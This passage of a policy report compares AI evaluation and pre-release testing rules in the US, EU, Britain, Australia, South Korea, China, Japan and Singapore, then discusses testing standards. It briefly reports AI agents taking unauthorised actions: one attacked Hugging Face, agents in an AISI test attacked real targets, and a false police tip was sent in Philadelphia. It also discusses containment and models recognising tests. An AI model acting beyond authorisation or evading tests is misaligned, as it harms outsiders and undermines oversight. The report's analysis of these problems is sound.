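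The incident strongly supports the reporting duty, since the government learned of it only when OpenAI got in touch. It gives weaker support for evaluating models before release, because the agent was an internal prototype that a test of finished products would not have covered. The duty to maintain security during development is more relevant, though an Australian regulator would find it hard to inspect work in California.

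One incident that did little damage probably does not explain the whole change, since Albanese already wanted guardrails and there had been other break-ins that summer. He also argued that public consent, or "social licence", was "absolutely critical" for Australia to benefit from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The 2025 plan was based on the judgement that existing laws would be enough, but by late 2026 ministers had seen a case in which those laws worked badly.

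Officials are still writing the legislation and have not said who will count as an independent evaluator, or whether the regulator will be able to block a release as well as punish a company afterwards. Australia has fewer than 30 million people and is an even smaller market than Britain, so its law will be a useful test of Reynolds's argument. But it has some bargaining power because it offers land and renewable energy for data centres, and OpenAI is helping to build a very large one outside Sydney.

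### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its stated aims include protecting people's rights and making the country more competitive. As in Europe, legislators used computing power as a substitute for evidence about particular models, but they left the threshold to a decree, which set it at 10²⁶ operations. Developers whose systems exceed the threshold have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain a process for handling accidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

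The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. That sum is negligible for a large developer, so the law's effect on frontier models will depend on the ministry's orders and on how much companies want to stay on good terms with it. The act also gives South Korea's AI safety institute a legal basis, which AISI lacks.

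China tests more AI services before launch than any other country covered here, but mostly for different dangers. Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The rules' stated purpose is to protect national security and the public interest while encouraging the technology. Officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have also tested models with their own questions before approving them.

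A technical document from February 2024 sets out how the assessment works. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and the model must give acceptable answers to 90% of those drawn. The company also prepares a set of questions that the model should refuse and a set of legitimate questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit is a good idea because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse almost everything. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

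These numbers make the rule easier to enforce than the EU's duty to follow the state of the art. But a model can still pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights. The document also tells companies to pay attention to malicious code, biological weapons and self-copying, but it sets no pass mark for them. A foreign government therefore learns little about a Chinese model's hacking skills from Beijing's approval. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public in China.

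Chinese officials have given more attention to extreme risks in voluntary guidance. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and its misuse to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends that developers grade and manage these risks.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that contains no penalties. In its summary of the bill, the government said it was legislating because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and because many people were anxious about it. Strict rules might have put Japan further behind, so the law promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate with the government. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give guidance. Japan's AI safety institute publishes advice on evaluation and red-teaming, but companies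 decide whether to follow it.

Singapore has concentrated on making testing practical. In 2022 it released AI Verify, a set of testing tools and principles, and in 2025 it ran a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. Many participants found that general-purpose test data did not fit their needs and they had to test the whole application in the setting where it was used. A hospital, for instance, needs to know whether a system summarises its patients' records correctly, which a medical exam score does not measure.

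This approach produces evidence about everyday failures that tests of frontier models tend to miss. Companies also have a reason to take part, since a good result can reassure customers. But customers seldom ask about the harm a model could do to strangers, and a developer that expected a bad result on a biological weapons test could choose not to volunteer. Voluntary testing is therefore better suited to assessing a product's reliability than to assessing catastrophic risk.

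### Who tests, and who can stop a release

Developers do much of the testing in all eight jurisdictions. Of the binding systems, only China's requires official approval before a public launch, and the EU has the clearest power to remove a frontier model because of an evaluation's findings.

| Jurisdiction | Who tests | When | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developers; federal officials if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No general power, though the government has used export controls |
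| European Union | Developers and, in most cases, outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own tests | Before release and throughout the model's life | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Britain | Developers; AISI if the developer agrees | Often before release | Nobody under a dedicated AI law |
| Australia (planned) | Developers and independent evaluators | Not yet settled | Not yet settled; the regulator will be able to impose penalties |
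| South Korea | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Throughout the system's life | The science ministry can order a company to stop a violation |
| China | Companies or testers they hire; officials may also test | Before a public launch | The Cyberspace Administration can withhold approval |
| Japan | Developers, with official guidance | When the developer chooses | Nobody under the AI law |
| Singapore | Companies and specialist testers | When the company chooses | Nobody under a dedicated AI law |

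## Standards for a sound evaluation

A law that requires developers to test their models works only if people agree on what counts as a proper test. The EU asks for evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and Australia plans to require independent ones, but neither requirement specifies how many attempts a tester should make or when a regulator should reject a result. Technical standards are written agreements on such matters.

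### What a standard has to cover

A test is valid if it measures the risk or ability it names. The AI institutes of nine countries and the EU give guidance on validity in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It advises testers to define what they are measuring before they start, justify their choice of tasks, and separate out other skills that could affect the result. For example, if a model has to read a photograph to diagnose a failed experiment, a low score could mean that it knows little biology or that it reads images badly. Testers should also check for an evaluation gap by asking whether the result would hold outside the test.

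A test is reliable if another competent tester would get the same result. A model's answers can vary even after the tester turns off the deliberate randomness in its output. The same model can also be more capable when hosted by one company than by another, for instance because one has compressed the parameters to save money. The network therefore wants testers to record the model version, the host, the settings and the exact code, and to keep full logs as well as the average score.

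A standard must also define adequate elicitation. Testers usually adjust their instructions and settings until the model does better, but if they do this on the questions used for the final score, that score will be too high. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests trying out adjustments on two to five questions, using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30% unseen for the final test.

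That advice has a cost. If a model answers half of 320 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/320) ≈ 0.055,

or 5.5 percentage points. If the tester keeps only 80 questions for the final test, the margin doubles to 11 points. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with a large set of questions can tune on a much smaller share of them.

Testers should report this uncertainty, but many do not. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models.

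Secure handling means keeping the questions out of training data and preventing agents from acting outside the test environment. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests attacked real targets. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, with new security controls in place.

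*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by three American standards and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for the same problem. It recommends that, where possible, testers let an agent reach only approved addresses, send its traffic through a gateway they monitor, and run it on systems they use only once. It also recommends that they assume agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and that they be able to shut agents down quickly.

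The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's rules or safeguards, whether or not it affects an outsider. This definition would probably cover the false police tip in Philadelphia, since it includes unauthorised communication with outside parties. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent. The agencies have not yet decided how to score an incident's severity, so two companies could rate the same event very differently.

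Finally, a standard should link the score to a decision. The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a companion paper in which the French institute INESIA advises testers with limited resources to start by asking which decision their work will inform and what results would change it. But only someone with political authority can decide how much risk is acceptable, and in Britain nobody has. This is the first gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified.

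### One benchmark against the list

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, is a well-made benchmark that meets some of these requirements but not others. It has 322 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, many of them with images. Each question lists several statements, and the model has to identify all the true ones to get any credit. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

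The test is a valid measure of whether a model can give good troubleshooting advice, but a much less certain measure of whether the model would help someone make a virus. Novices in the Massachusetts trial got no significant benefit on the core tasks from models of about the same generation, so officials can't treat a high score as proof of uplift.

Reliability is fairly good because a computer can mark the answers against a fixed key, but the key itself is the weak point. The experts' average score of 22.1% may mean that the questions are very hard, or that virologists would dispute some of the key's answers. A second group of specialists could check this by answering the questions independently and discussing any disagreements.

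Elicitation has become harder since 2025 because newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, refuse to answer some test questions. Testers therefore have to report refusals as well as scores.

With 322 questions, a score of 43.8% has a margin of error of about 5.4 points either way, so luck with the choice of questions is unlikely to explain o3's lead over the average expert. Götting and colleagues kept the questions private, which helps security but prevents most outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

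The benchmark does not specify what score is dangerous. OpenAI set a warning level for its own version, but GPT-6 Astra scores so far above it that a higher score would not change the company's decision. A government could reasonably respond to a high score by funding a laboratory trial or asking for stronger safeguards, but it should not use the score to estimate how many novices could make a virus.

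### Who writes the standards

NIST staff write guidance, publish it in draft and revise it after public comment. NIST released a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft gives voluntary guidance on choosing and running benchmarks, and on analysing and reporting the results. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less suited to subjective tasks or ones that involve people.

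The network of national institutes, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, builds on NIST's work. AISI says members met in San Diego in late 2025 to look for agreement on good practice. The guidance followed in July 2026 and is mainly for independent testers.

The network covers only automated tests of models. It leaves out red-teaming, trials with people, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also leaves most questions about testing agents to other documents, although members plan to work on agents next. Governments have agreed first on the tests that are easiest to standardise. They do not yet have an equivalent agreement on simulated break-ins and laboratory trials, which provide much of the evidence on the most serious risks.

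ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations, develop AI standards through a joint committee. National standards bodies send experts, who revise each standard over several drafts. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process commonly takes about three years. The best-known result, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. An auditor can certify that a company follows it, but the certificate does not show that the company's tests are valid. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers AI testing.

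In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write standards through a similar committee. Their work can have more legal force, because the Commission requests standards to support particular laws. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A company can use another method but then has to show that it is good enough. Companies therefore have a strong interest in what these committees write, and they employ many of the experts who serve on them.

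AISI has no formal role in setting standards, but it wants to influence them. On 12 October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which responds to a commitment the prime minister made at the UN three weeks earlier. AISI argues that AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It considers new technical practices and controls for this stage the most urgent. AISI hopes to develop them with companies and other governments' technical bodies. It does not want to make them compulsory, but says they could later inform formal standards.

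Under the statement, a testing standard has to cover internal evaluations, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, as well as finished models. The American practices, published the same month, are an example of more detailed guidance for that stage. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and call for drills and channels for outsiders to report incidents.

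| Document | Written by | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks | NIST | Voluntary; initial draft from January, which the network was still citing in July |
| *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* | The network of national institutes | Voluntary; published in July |
| *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary; version 1.0 published in October |
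| *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* | AISI | Statement published in October; may inform later standards |
| Standards for high-risk AI under the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC | Late; the Commission had wanted them by April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | ISO and IEC | Published in 2023; companies can obtain certification |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI | ISO and IEC | An overview of testing came out in 2025, with further parts to follow |

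None of these documents tells a government at what score it should stop a release.

### The OECD roadmap

The essay on the OECD's policy site, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, is more about how to organise testing than about what makes a particular test good. It gives its authors' views, not the official position of the OECD. The steps are:

1. Balance common tests with versions adapted to different languages, cultures and uses.
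2. Test throughout a system's life, including after release.
3. Build up the supporting organisations, including qualified examiners, and find ways to explain results to different audiences while protecting companies' confidential information.
4. Adapt tests to the technology and to each company's role, since a hospital that uses a model needs different tests from the company that built it.
5. Develop tests through an efficient process that people trust, with contributions from industry, government, universities and civil society around the world.

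Two countries can compare results most easily if they run identical tests, but a test written in English may miss failures in Swahili. They could share the scoring rules and report format while each writes some of its own questions.

The fifth step contains another trade-off, since consulting more people usually takes longer. The essay points to NIST's "Zero Draft" project as a way to speed up consultation. NIST gathers comments, writes a first version of a standard and passes it to a standards organisation, whose members work from that draft but still have to agree on the final text.

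The roadmap also argues that if countries accept similar evaluations, a company can avoid repeating much of the work in each market, which would make it easier for new companies to compete. The argument would apply whether testing is voluntary or compulsory.

### A law that waited for its standards

The EU has had to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the law's standards were late. These duties apply to AI used in areas such as hiring, lending and policing, and to AI in some regulated products, such as toys. Companies have to manage risks, keep records, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for AI used in those areas and a year later for AI in products.

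The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the supporting standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until October 2025. That month they also shortened their procedures to try to finish the main standards by the end of 2026, which would still have been after the first duties began.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It cited the lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools, and said that member states had been slow to appoint the authorities and assessment bodies that would apply the rules. The Commission argued that going ahead anyway would slow innovation and raise costs for companies and public authorities.

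The record supports these reasons, but standards bodies caused only part of the delay. The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The delay also applied to duties that depend less on new technical methods, such as keeping records. Legislators could have let some of those duties begin on time, though companies would then have had to comply in two stages.

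In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the amendment had come into force on the 27th, six days before the first duties were due to start. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the duties for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start soon after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than these two dates. The final law instead fixes the dates. That is an improvement, because under the proposal companies would have gained time whenever a committee worked slowly, and their own employees sit on the committees. This would have been a problem even if nobody delayed on purpose. If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027, the Commission can write its own technical specifications, or companies will have to show compliance in some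 other way.

The EU also lacked finished standards for its duties for frontier models, but it relied on the voluntary Code of Practice instead of postponing those duties in this way. The network's guidance notes that the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both within the test and outside it.

### Whether it is too early to set standards

Writing standards now could lock in poor methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. It adds that the industry's new safety practices often fit badly with established risk management methods. Even the network, which wrote its guidance to record good practice, says that nobody can yet measure how far a model recognises a test without mentioning it. If a standard required testers to search a model's written reasoning for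 mentions of being tested, the results could give false reassurance, and companies might keep using the method after better ones appeared because regulators accepted it.

Without a standard, though, each developer chooses its own danger levels and decides how to test for them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 of the 20 companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks had done so by December 2025. A company under commercial pressure can lower its standard of proof without breaking any rule. This is a more immediate danger than an outdated standard because it affects every release.

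OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to establish "consensus safeguards today" and strengthen them as they learn. The approach is sensible, but a leading developer also has an interest in safeguards that it already meets. Governments would need to commit to dates for reviewing the first version, or they might never strengthen it.

A standard can safely require testers to keep full logs, use separate questions for tuning and for the final score, and contain agents securely, because these practices do not depend on unsettled science. For most other choices, the standard could specify what testers must report and let them choose the method.

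The rule for scoring repeated attempts can greatly change an evaluation's result. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a hacking task and makes five independent attempts. If the tester counts the task as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, the chance of solving it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If most of the attempts have to succeed, the chance is only 6%. The first rule suits a threat from an attacker who can keep trying, and the second suits a product that has to work dependably. A standard does not need to choose between them if it requires testers to state their rule and report the number of successes and attempts.

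A useful report would also include the model version, the computing budget, the software around the model, whether the safeguards were on, how the tester searched for cheating, and the margin of error. The network recommends recording nearly all of this. It also describes preregistration as best practice. Testers would write down and approve their plan before they begin, which would make selective reporting harder.

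In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should give readers enough information to understand and trust a result. It says they should withhold material such as dangerous test questions and methods of getting past safeguards.

Reporting rules do not stop a developer from running a weak test and describing it honestly. Someone has to be able to read the report, conclude that the computing budget was too small or the tasks were irrelevant, and order a better test. A reporting standard would at least let officials see a test's weaknesses without first negotiating for the details.
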